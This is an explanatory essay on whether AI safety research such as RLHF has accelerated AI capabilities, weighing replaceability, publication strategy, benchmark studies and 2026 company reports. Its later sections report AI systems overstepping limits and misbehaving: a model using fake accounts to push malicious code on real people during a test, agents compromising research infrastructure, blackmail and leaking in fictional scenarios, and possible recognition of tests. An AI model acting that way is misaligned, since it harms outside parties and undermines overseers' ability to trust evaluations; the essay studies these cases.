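Removing one research group delays a discovery more when fewer other groups are working on the same problem. Suppose each group has a 20% chance of solving it in any given year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Removing one group lowers that chance to 87% and lengthens the average wait by about two weeks. With only two groups, the chance is 36%, and removing one lowers it to 20% and lengthens the average wait by more than two years.

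Chain-of-thought prompting was closer to the case with ten groups, since anyone with a subscription to AI Dungeon could discover it by accident. Applying RLHF to large language models was closer to the case with two, because few groups had both a large pretrained model and a reason to persist. Böhm's smaller system shows that others had the idea, but it is weaker evidence that they would soon have made it work at OpenAI's scale.

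Merton also argued that additional discoverers of the same thing can matter. A discovery changes a science only if other scientists notice it, and many published discoveries went unnoticed until somebody made them again. Each further discoverer makes it more likely that people will notice. For example, Robertson's post on GPT-3 had little visible effect, while Google's paper made chain-of-thought prompting a standard technique. Google's researchers may have been important for spreading the technique even if they weren't needed to discover it.

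### Credit flows to the famous

Fame distorts the record of who discovered what. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton describes how well-known scientists get more credit than obscure ones for similar work. His main evidence comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist told her that the world "tends to give the credit to already famous people". Merton found this testimony persuasive because the laureates benefited from the extra credit.

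He also cites two papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby worked on together and published back to back, taking turns as first author. The paper that listed Lewontin first, who was better known, received about 525 citations, and the other about 310. The comparison is imperfect because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results, which more people may have wanted to cite. Merton's original 1968 paper on the effect is another example. He admitted that it had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been a co-author.

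OpenAI and Google are much better known than Akrour's group in France or the players of AI Dungeon, so people who judge by famous papers will tend to overstate what the two companies originated. They will also tend to overstate how hard the companies were to replace, because the likely replacements are little known. But companies are more likely to try a method from OpenAI than the same method from a forum post, so a famous group can bring a technique into use sooner even if it didn't think of it first.

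### Did good ideas lie idle?

Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on 15 February 2023, partly in reply to Christiano. It mainly disputed his claim that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. That claim resembles the economists' idea of an efficient market, in which someone has already taken any easy gain. Conjecture answered that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an improvement that seemed obvious to one of them might not have occurred to anyone else.

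Conjecture's example was the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting, which it said had "drastically" slowed progress. Google's paper on the technique came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on *Chain-of-thought reasoning*. He describes this as a case of people learning that a released model was much more capable than they had thought.

A commenter doubted that this mattered, because earlier models had not been good enough to make much use of the prompt. The commenter also asked what difference it had made to train models to write chains of thought, since ChatGPT did not depend on it. Conjecture pointed to Google's PaLM and argued that more impressive models attract attention and investment.

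The test scores mostly support the commenter's view of the early years. Even with a chain-of-thought prompt, the original GPT-3 failed most GSM8K problems. The prompt helped more on easier problems, so the model did have some unused ability in 2020, but not enough to make a reliable product.

Conjecture was right that training models to write chains of thought would matter, as o1 showed in September 2024. But o1 came 32 months after Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting, and by then every major lab had known about the prompt for years. The labs were evidently missing something else, such as better base models or a working method of reinforcement learning, so learning of the prompt in 2020 would probably not have led them to o1 much sooner.

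RLHF would have been a better example for Conjecture. OpenAI had made the method work well on summaries by 2020, yet before ChatGPT, nearly all the serious work on RLHF for large language models was done at OpenAI or under people who had left it. Habryka recalled Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that a lack of RLHF was probably not holding back commercial AI, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. ChatGPT's success counts against the argument as he recalled it, although Christiano credits much of that success to the interface.

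It also matters who else would have developed the method. Conjecture warned that if every alignment researcher assumes somebody else will do the same work, their small accelerations add up. Suppose three safety teams are each about to develop a method that no one else will develop for two years. Each team can truthfully say that its own work makes little difference, but together they bring the method forward by two years. This fits the history of RLHF quite well. The people most likely to replace Christiano at the time were other safety researchers, so he was easier to replace than safety researchers as a group.

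### Does an early gain compound?

Conjecture also argued that a small advance today can make dangerous AI arrive much sooner, because progress compounds. It illustrated this with a graph of two exponential curves, in which a small early increase led to a much earlier catastrophe.

Commenters pointed out that the increase in the graph was large, amounting to a full doubling of AI capability, or between a third and a half of all the time left. One of them also explained why compounding doesn't increase the time saved on an exponential curve. Suppose capability doubles every year and AI becomes dangerous at 64 times today's level, which is six years away. A discovery that raises capability by 10% today brings the danger about seven weeks closer, because the field would otherwise have needed about seven weeks to improve by 10%. The same discovery in the fifth year would also save about seven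 weeks. The time saved stays constant even as the absolute gap between the two curves grows.

Another commenter thought the argument might work if progress were faster than exponential. On such a curve, a 10% improvement saves more time if it comes early, but still only as much time as the rest of the field would have needed to make the same improvement.

In its replies, Conjecture called the graph an intuition pump and gave an example. If a discovery brings in $2 billion of investment, and this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all AI investment grows at that rate, the extra money remains the same share of the total.

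A discovery can still have a larger effect if it changes how fast the field moves, for instance by attracting a larger share of investors' money or more students to AI. Habryka thought ChatGPT had done this. His claim is about how people reacted to a product, so the shape of a growth curve isn't enough to settle it.

### Would a delay have been worth having?

Even if safety research brought RLHF forward, a delay might not have helped much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. His argument relies on an overhang, which is capability that existing models or hardware could already provide but that nobody has drawn out.

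He also expects most of the useful safety research to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so he values time at that stage more than time years earlier. He thinks these two effects cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF. The history of chain-of-thought monitoring gives him some support. Researchers could propose it in 2022, but they learned much more once they had reasoning models to study.

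Conjecture objected that nobody can draw a clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. In its view, each advance is a gamble, because researchers have no theory for predicting which abilities are safe in which models. A trick that is harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in its successors, and if people learn it early, they will build it into those successors from the start.

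A commenter replied that this was no rebuttal, since Christiano's point was that discovering capabilities has the side benefit of reducing overhangs. Another commenter described two extreme cases. In the first, an overhang is the only thing keeping people from building AGI, so closing it would be bad. In the second, AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and someone can press a button that produces five years of progress today, followed by a five-year pause. AGI still arrives in ten years, but people get five extra years to study more advanced systems.

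An early discovery resembles that button only if someone would almost certainly have made it later anyway, and making it early didn't attract extra money or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT clearly attracted extra money, so it isn't much like the button. The 2017 paper on backflips and Atari games is more like it, because few investors noticed the paper.

There is also a little evidence on whether fast progress now leads to slower progress later. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies, in which a large advance did not seem to change the rate of progress afterwards. This is evidence against Christiano's view that slower progress later will make up for much of the lost time. But the commenter called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

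The date of the acceleration matters too. One commenter thought that faster progress had been good until roughly GPT-3 and bad since then, because the earlier progress gave people more time to react to AI while the stakes were low. Conjecture put the turning point at around GPT-2. The 2017 paper came before both models, and InstructGPT and ChatGPT came after them. Someone who accepts either view could approve of the early work on RLHF and regret what companies later did with it.

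### A simple model

The simplest way to combine these questions is to say that

harm = months of acceleration × value of a month

Safety research sped AI up by D × S months, where D is how many months later the technique would have come without safety research and S is the share of overall AI progress that would have been lost during that delay. For example, if RLHF would have come a year later, and progress would have been 5% slower until then, the acceleration is 12 × 0.05, or 0.6 months.

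The value of a month depends on whether any of it comes back. A commenter on Conjecture's post suggested that bringing AI forward by a year now might lead to half a year of slower progress later. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the two cancel out. In general, with R as the share of time that comes back and K as the value of later time relative to present time,

harm = D × S × (1 − R × K)

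in months of present-day time. The inputs in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| What changes | D (months) | S | R | K | Harm (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 5% | 0 | – | 0.6 |
| Others were close behind | 3 | 5% | 0 | – | 0.15 |
| The technique mattered more | 12 | 20% | 0 | – | 2.4 |
| Half the time comes back | 12 | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Later time is worth twice as much | 12 | 5% | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
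| Later time is worth four times as much | 12 | 5% | 0.5 | 4 | −0.6 |

The answer ranges from a loss of 2.4 months to a gain of 0.6 months, even though the inventor of RLHF is the same in every case. The formula doesn't include who invented RLHF, which matters only for deciding who is responsible for the result. Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for ChatGPT, which range from one to 16 weeks, cover only D × S. Neither settled on a value for R or K.

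Another comment under the post offers a model for safety research as a whole. It multiplies three numbers:

- A is the share of AI researchers who work on preventing catastrophe, perhaps 1% to 10%.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would achieve by trying. The comment guesses 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The comment guesses 10.

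With A at 10%, the harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or 10% of the benefit of the safety research. With A at 1%, the harm is 1% of the benefit. The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1%, partly because AI progress also depends on things other than research, such as better chips.

The guess for B is the most doubtful. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as they would if they were trying to, B is 100% and the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit. According to the commenter, many people in AI safety believe something like this, and some put B at ten times that level for good alignment work, which would make the harm at least as large as the benefit.

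Safety research could also have done little for capabilities on average and still have produced one or two techniques that sped them up a great deal. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 placed him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. If he was right, he sped up capabilities far more than a typical capabilities researcher did, so B for his work was well over 100%.

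### Evidence from benchmarks

The most systematic evidence on how safety relates to capabilities comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues analyzed the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for 71% of the variation.

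They then used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, to check whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on safety benchmarks. It is 100% if both rankings put the models in the same order, 0% if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
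|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | 20.1% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −37.3% |
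| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also observe that researchers increasingly apply the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that people can't easily check, to process-based feedback that improves mathematics scores.

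The MT-Bench result is the most relevant to RLHF. Some of the best base models outscored many chat models on it, which suggests that general ability can partly make up for a lack of such training.

None of this shows that safety research sped AI up. Ren and colleagues compared finished models and did not track what any piece of research led to. Their correlations mostly suggest that more capable models do better on certain safety tests, but the acceleration argument depends on the reverse, that safety work makes models more capable. The strength of a correlation also doesn't determine whether a property is important or a benchmark is good. They left out some areas with no established benchmarks, including transparency, so their study doesn't cover reading a model's chain of thought.

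Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and found that safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. So "safety" in these studies is not one quantity that either rises with capabilities or doesn't. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found the same problem in the part of BBQ where the text supplies the answer. According to Desai and colleagues, companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only measure of bias for new commercial models.

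*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model has to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test also did better on R-Judge overall, with a correlation of 71% between knowledge scores and balanced accuracy. But they were hardly better at recognising safe records as safe, where the correlation was 16%. The apparent link between safety and capabilities can therefore depend on how researchers score a single test.

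Small samples can also mislead. The 16% correlation was 85% when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, but many belonged to the same few families.

Greater capability does not reliably make agents safer either. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several other benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack.

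### Scaling laws and interpretability

Two other cases often come up in this argument. The first is scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. They let a company use small experiments to forecast the result of a very expensive one before paying for it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei and Radford, published the best-known paper in 2020.

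Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* says that several of the company's future founders developed these scaling laws in 2019, and that the results partly justified the effort to train GPT-3, which the same team led. The link to capabilities is therefore much more direct than for RLHF. But Joel Hestness and colleagues had already published the idea in 2017, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. The OpenAI team developed a more precise version for language models and was willing to bet a great deal of money on it.

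It is hard to say how much sooner this brought large language models. Christiano tends to think such developments follow from fundamentals such as cheaper computing. Conjecture thinks the field could have taken a quite different path, perhaps with many small specialised systems, if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scale. If Conjecture is right, scaling laws and GPT-3 did far more than RLHF to speed up today's kind of AI.

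Calling this safety research is a stretch, however. People who worried about AI did the work, but it was about making models more capable. The case supports the claim that safety-minded people sped AI up, which is different from the claim that safety research did so as a side effect. One commenter on Conjecture's post considered deliberate acceleration a much bigger issue than accidental acceleration.

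The second case comes from interpretability research. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the next word will be the one that followed it before. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to find out which abilities an alternative to the transformer lacked, and designed a new architecture, H3, to provide them.

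Here safety-motivated research contributed to capabilities work, and the link is easy to trace. But similar memory tests had existed since at least 2014, so the designers might well have found the weakness without that research. Nearly all leading language models still use transformers, which suggests that the effect on the pace of AI has so far been small.

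## What should safety researchers do differently, if anything?

The history of RLHF suggests that safety researchers can speed up AI without meaning to, and that of chain-of-thought prompting suggests that AI may speed up without their help. People who accept both points still disagree about what researchers should do. Some say researchers should avoid methods that make AI more useful, or keep such methods private. Others say they should leave useful methods to companies, build more of them, or work on laws and standards first. Much of the disagreement is about how much future safety research will speed up AI, as RLHF seems to have done.

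### Avoid making AI more capable

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. They suggest that more cautious researchers go further and choose methods that have almost no effect on general capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, a model's ability to detect inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could raise the detection score just by building a better classifier. But some methods improve detection while leaving accuracy about the same, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for those.

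Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer two excuses for advancing capabilities. Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. Others say that a team with good motives should race ahead of its competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead, and think the money might do more good in safety research.

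Defenders of the standard admit that the balance between the two effects is what matters. They still prefer a simple rule, because researchers under competitive pressure will find reasons to think their own useful method is worth it. Researchers can also use the rule to decide when to move on. If work on resisting hostile inputs turned out to be the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

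One critic of the rule thinks it gives up too much safety for too little delay. Suppose one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while another takes the same effort and yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The rule favours the first project. The critic would compare them with

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

where X is how bad a unit of acceleration is compared with how good a unit of safety is. The first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is less than 9.

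The two sides also disagree about what counts as a capability. The critic points out that companies hesitate to release a system that confidently says false things, so even research on honesty makes AI easier to sell. Defenders answer that commercial value is different from general ability. They add that anyone who worries about every possible effect on investment would have to stop talking about the dangers of AI, because such talk also attracts investors.

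This distinction is reasonable but fits the history badly. RLHF probably sped up AI mainly by making models more useful, and reinforcement learning made InstructGPT slightly worse at some standard tests. A researcher who measured only general capabilities might well have judged it acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika were wary of this kind of training for another reason, that users prefer smarter models, and that judgment was better than the result their test would have given.

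### Keep some results private

A researcher who has found something useful can limit who learns of it. The case for doing so is strongest when a few safety researchers can get most of the benefit from the result and capabilities researchers would otherwise take years to find it. MIRI, for example, tried to run its visible thoughts project privately.

In 2023 the debate over whether to hold back safety research was largely about interpretability. People who understand how a model works might use that knowledge to build a better one, and the H3 architecture was a recent example. But one defender of open interpretability research could not name a leading model that owed its accuracy to such work, so the evidence for restraint was one architecture that few companies used. Chain-of-thought prompting adds little to the case, because it was already public and would have been hard to contain.

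By 2026 companies were the ones keeping results private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Safety researchers give the same reason for secrecy, but a company with no interest in safety would also give it to protect its trade secrets.

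Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the best case against this kind of secrecy. Competitors rarely share details in private, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from publications. People have tried private sharing, but she says it is very difficult in practice. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how those rivals train or monitor their models, but find too little detail to help much. Secrecy also shuts out scientists at universities and elsewhere, who have less to gain from going fast and would probably trade safety against speed differently.

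Cotra accepts some redactions, and METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code. This suggests a compromise in which researchers publish how a model failed and how they know, but withhold instructions for making it more capable. The compromise works for failures such as a fake account or a stolen password, but it is harder to apply when the risk is the speed of AI progress, because competitors can learn which method to try from evidence that it speeds up research. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

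### Leave to companies what they will do anyway

In one online discussion of RLHF, a participant tentatively argued that safety researchers should leave its development to capabilities researchers and study how it could fail, for instance by teaching an AI to win approval instead of doing what people really want. The participant's reasoning was that companies will obviously use human feedback to train AI to do what they want, and that the reason to worry about AI is that this won't be enough.

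The participant was not sure of this, and another person agreed with it only as a rule of thumb. Safety researchers may test versions of a method that companies would not, as Redwood Research did when it tried to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. The second person also recalled that ten years earlier, people had despaired of writing human values into a reward function. If everyone now assumes that companies will train models to learn values from feedback, that is progress that safety researchers helped bring about.

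The main difficulty with the strategy is judging what companies will do anyway. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone outside OpenAI's circle was working on RLHF for large language models, so the answer was less obvious then than it looks now.

A better guide is who gains from the work. A company that stops its chatbot from insulting customers keeps most of the benefit, so it will pay for the research. Theoretical work on how very advanced agents might fail could help every developer a little, but no single company has much reason to fund it. By this test, safety researchers add most where the benefits are spread widely or lie far in the future. Such work is also harder to evaluate, because nobody can yet try it on the systems it is meant for.

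### Build safety methods that companies want

The opposite advice is to develop safety methods that also improve products, because companies under pressure from competitors are more likely to adopt them. This is why OpenAI emphasized the negative alignment tax it found in process supervision. Hendrycks and Mazeika support a mild form of this advice. They expect future developers to weigh the benefits of each safety feature against its drawbacks, so they want researchers to reduce those drawbacks now. They cite an estimate for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, which still causes problems today.

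RLHF is the precedent for this strategy. It spread because customers liked the result, and it gave companies a working way to influence what their models do. One objection is that companies adopt methods that fix the failures customers notice. Customers are annoyed at once by a chatbot that ignores instructions, but they would be pleased with one that behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise. MONA was meant for something closer to the second problem, and companies have shown little sign of adopting it.

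The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives some support to both sides in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, and that they keep improving even though people can no longer reliably supervise everything the models do. He considers it very good news that models show little sign of scheming, because this lets developers use one model to monitor another. But he thinks that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved.

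The usefulness argument extends only partly to capabilities research itself. Some people say this research makes AI safer because a smarter system understands better what people want. That is true of ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a medical scan, but it does not help with an AI that is trying to cause harm. That risk depends on how safe systems are once they are capable enough to be dangerous, and reaching that point sooner doesn't make them safer.

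A company can apply the same strategy to itself. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for everyone by showing that it can build AI responsibly. In a defence of the idea reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he has repeatedly learned that it works much better when the company is at the frontier. He lists things Anthropic did for safety at a cost to its business, such as using strict filters against biological weapons and supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular.

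He was answering Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies and whose less flattering list included $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy. The revision dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility. A company that has to stay at the frontier to have influence will find it hard to keep a promise to stop. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is well suited to problems that its approach can solve, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems are harder.

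### Put governance first

Technical safety research might even increase risk if nobody enforces its recommendations. Suppose researchers show that developers need a new set of safeguards. Careful companies would adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore them, pull ahead, attract more investment, and use their better models to speed up their own research. On this view, a reckless company is most likely to take the lead when safety research is strong and regulation is weak.

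As an invented example of how the gap could grow, suppose a reckless company's models improve by 10% a month and a careful company's by only 8%, because its safety checks slow it down. After two years, the reckless company's models would be ahead by a factor of about 1.6. If new research had persuaded the careful company at the start to add checks that cut its rate to 6%, the factor would be about 2.4.

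The argument applies only to safety methods that slow a company down. RLHF didn't slow companies down, so careful ones gained from using it. This is a good reason to want useful safety methods, and it also means that laws matter most for safeguards that are expensive and bring no commercial benefit.

Technical work can backfire in a second way. A household robot that sometimes injures people won't sell. If researchers fix the faults that show up in testing, the company can sell the robot even if it has other faults that appear only in more powerful versions. Each fix still does some good when failures get worse gradually, but if a system looks safe right up to the point where it becomes catastrophic, the fixes may mainly help it reach the market.

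Events in the summer of 2026 tested how far companies will slow down voluntarily. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It then restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence of dangerous hacking ability. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% within a week, but researchers increased their use of other models by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. On these figures, total use fell by only about 2%.

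The restriction may still have achieved its purpose, since work on the most dangerous model moved behind stronger controls. But it did little to slow research as a whole. The two-week pause at one company was far shorter than the delays Christiano had expected in December 2022. He thought concern about risk would delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical bad case.

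Barak doubts that a longer pause is feasible and is not confident that governments would use the time well. Cotra has a more practical objection to putting governance first. She thinks durable safety will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, but nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A law that requires companies to meet a standard is of little use until somebody can write the standard. Governance therefore depends on technical research that produces evidence about risk, which doesn't need to make any product better.

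### Publish, share or withhold

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that halves how often models deceive their users and also makes models more useful. The researcher could publish it, share it privately with a few careful companies, or withhold it. The numbers in this example are invented.

Let one point be the good done in a month if every company used the method. Publishing gets it into 80% of AI use, which is worth 0.8 points a month, and speeds up AI progress by 3%. Sharing it privately reaches 30% of use, worth 0.3 points a month, and speeds up progress by only 0.5%, because fewer companies have the method and nobody outside hears of it. Private sharing also costs a point in lawyers and negotiation. Both the good and the harm last until somebody else publishes the same method. If that takes D months, and a month of acceleration does C points of harm, then

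publishing = D × (0.8 − 0.03 × C)

sharing privately = D × (0.3 − 0.005 × C) − 1

Withholding scores zero. The next group publishes after 24 months if replaceability is low, 8 months if it is medium, and 2 months if it is high.

| Replaceability | Harm from a month of acceleration (C) | Publish | Share privately | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Medium | 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
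| High | 10 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Low | 40 | −9.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Medium | 40 | −3.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| High | 40 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

How close another group is to the same result doesn't affect the choice between publishing and withholding here, because being easier to replace reduces the good and the harm of publishing in the same proportion. Publishing is better whenever C is below about 27.

Replaceability does matter for private sharing. As replaceability rises, the head start gets shorter, but the penalty for the effort of arranging it stays at one point. When nobody else is close, private sharing is the best choice for any C between about 22 and 52. With medium replaceability that range narrows to between 25 and 35, and with high replaceability it is never the best choice. Cotra's remarks on how hard private sharing is suggest that the one-point penalty may be too low.

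The model also assumes that the next group would publish the same method. A product team might instead publish a version that is just as useful but only half as good at preventing deception, and other companies might use that version for a year. If the researcher published first, 80% of AI use would have the better version for those 12 months, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 12, or 4.8 points. With high replaceability and C at 40, publishing would then score 4.0 instead of −0.8. Publishing first is worth most when the researcher's version is safer than the one that would otherwise become standard, and this is the best argument for safety researchers to work on something companies are about to do anyway.

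### When AI systems do the research

In 2026 AI systems began to do a substantial share of the research at leading companies, so a safety researcher's replacement might now be an AI system. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote.

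The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, double the share in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

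Agents can do some alignment research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the researcher's problem from the example above. Each agent worked on one of ten known failures, such as deception or flattery. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the test scores to improve its next attempt. It also had to preserve the model's general abilities, so it measured both safety and capabilities, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

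The best methods greatly reduced the failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for, and on models more than four times as large. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each on the same problems, and the agents' best methods did better. Starting the agents with the humans' ideas didn't help. Eight hours is short for a research project, and people might have done better with a month, but a company can also run many agents for a month.

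For failures that a test can measure, replaceability is probably already high and rising. A safety researcher who spends a year lowering a deception score is doing work that an agent may soon do in a day. This strengthens the case for leaving such work to companies, provided they assign agents to it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) observes that AI companies are concentrating on automating capabilities research, one measurable task at a time. He or she urges safety researchers to build more benchmarks so that AI gets better at safety research just as quickly.

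People still have to decide what to measure. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments, which suits today's agents, from conceptual work on what alignment should mean and how to tell whether a system has it. It groups test design with the conceptual work, although researchers now usually design tests alongside the experiments and often find this the hardest part. It is also hard to score whether a safety method will keep working in a smarter model.

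Barak disagrees with people who think alignment is now good enough to hand the rest of the problem to AI. He expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, with AI helping, and points out that companies will meanwhile use the same systems for increasingly important work.

### What alignment training has achieved

The researcher in the example knew that the method halved the failure rate, but real researchers know only that it did so in tests. With C at 10, publishing does more good than harm only if the method cuts failures in real use by at least 19%. The reduction could easily be smaller than that if the model has partly learned to recognise tests.

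Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard this is to judge. The UK AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested.

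In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and give less credit to alignment training and other safeguards. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on that report, so it is more a judgment about the evidence Anthropic offered than a direct study of the models.

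If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, acceleration is more harmful now than when Christiano defended RLHF, because each gain in capability removes some of what has kept AI safe so far. In the example, that raises C and strengthens the case for restraint. There may also be little time left. In another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

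Their finding also makes better alignment methods more valuable, since the existing ones seem to have done less than their developers hoped. A researcher could reasonably draw either conclusion, but work that shows whether alignment training has succeeded fits both best. This work doesn't make models more capable, and companies need it to judge any other safety method properly.

### People who have changed their minds

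Several people who helped build today's AI now want it to develop more slowly. According to Cotra, the misaligned behaviour that came to light in 2026 and what looks like even faster progress led a number of researchers and industry leaders to think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

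Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay in September, the same day OpenAI announced its progress in automating research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI同日发布两份文件*, a Chinese report on the two documents, adds that Pachocki thinks no laboratory has made alignment and monitoring reliable enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants companies to hold back until they share common safety standards. He also recalled being shaken by a 2023 breakthrough in reasoning models, less because of the test scores than because people might soon live alongside machines smarter than themselves.

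These people changed their minds about the pace of AI as a whole, which is a different question from whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF.

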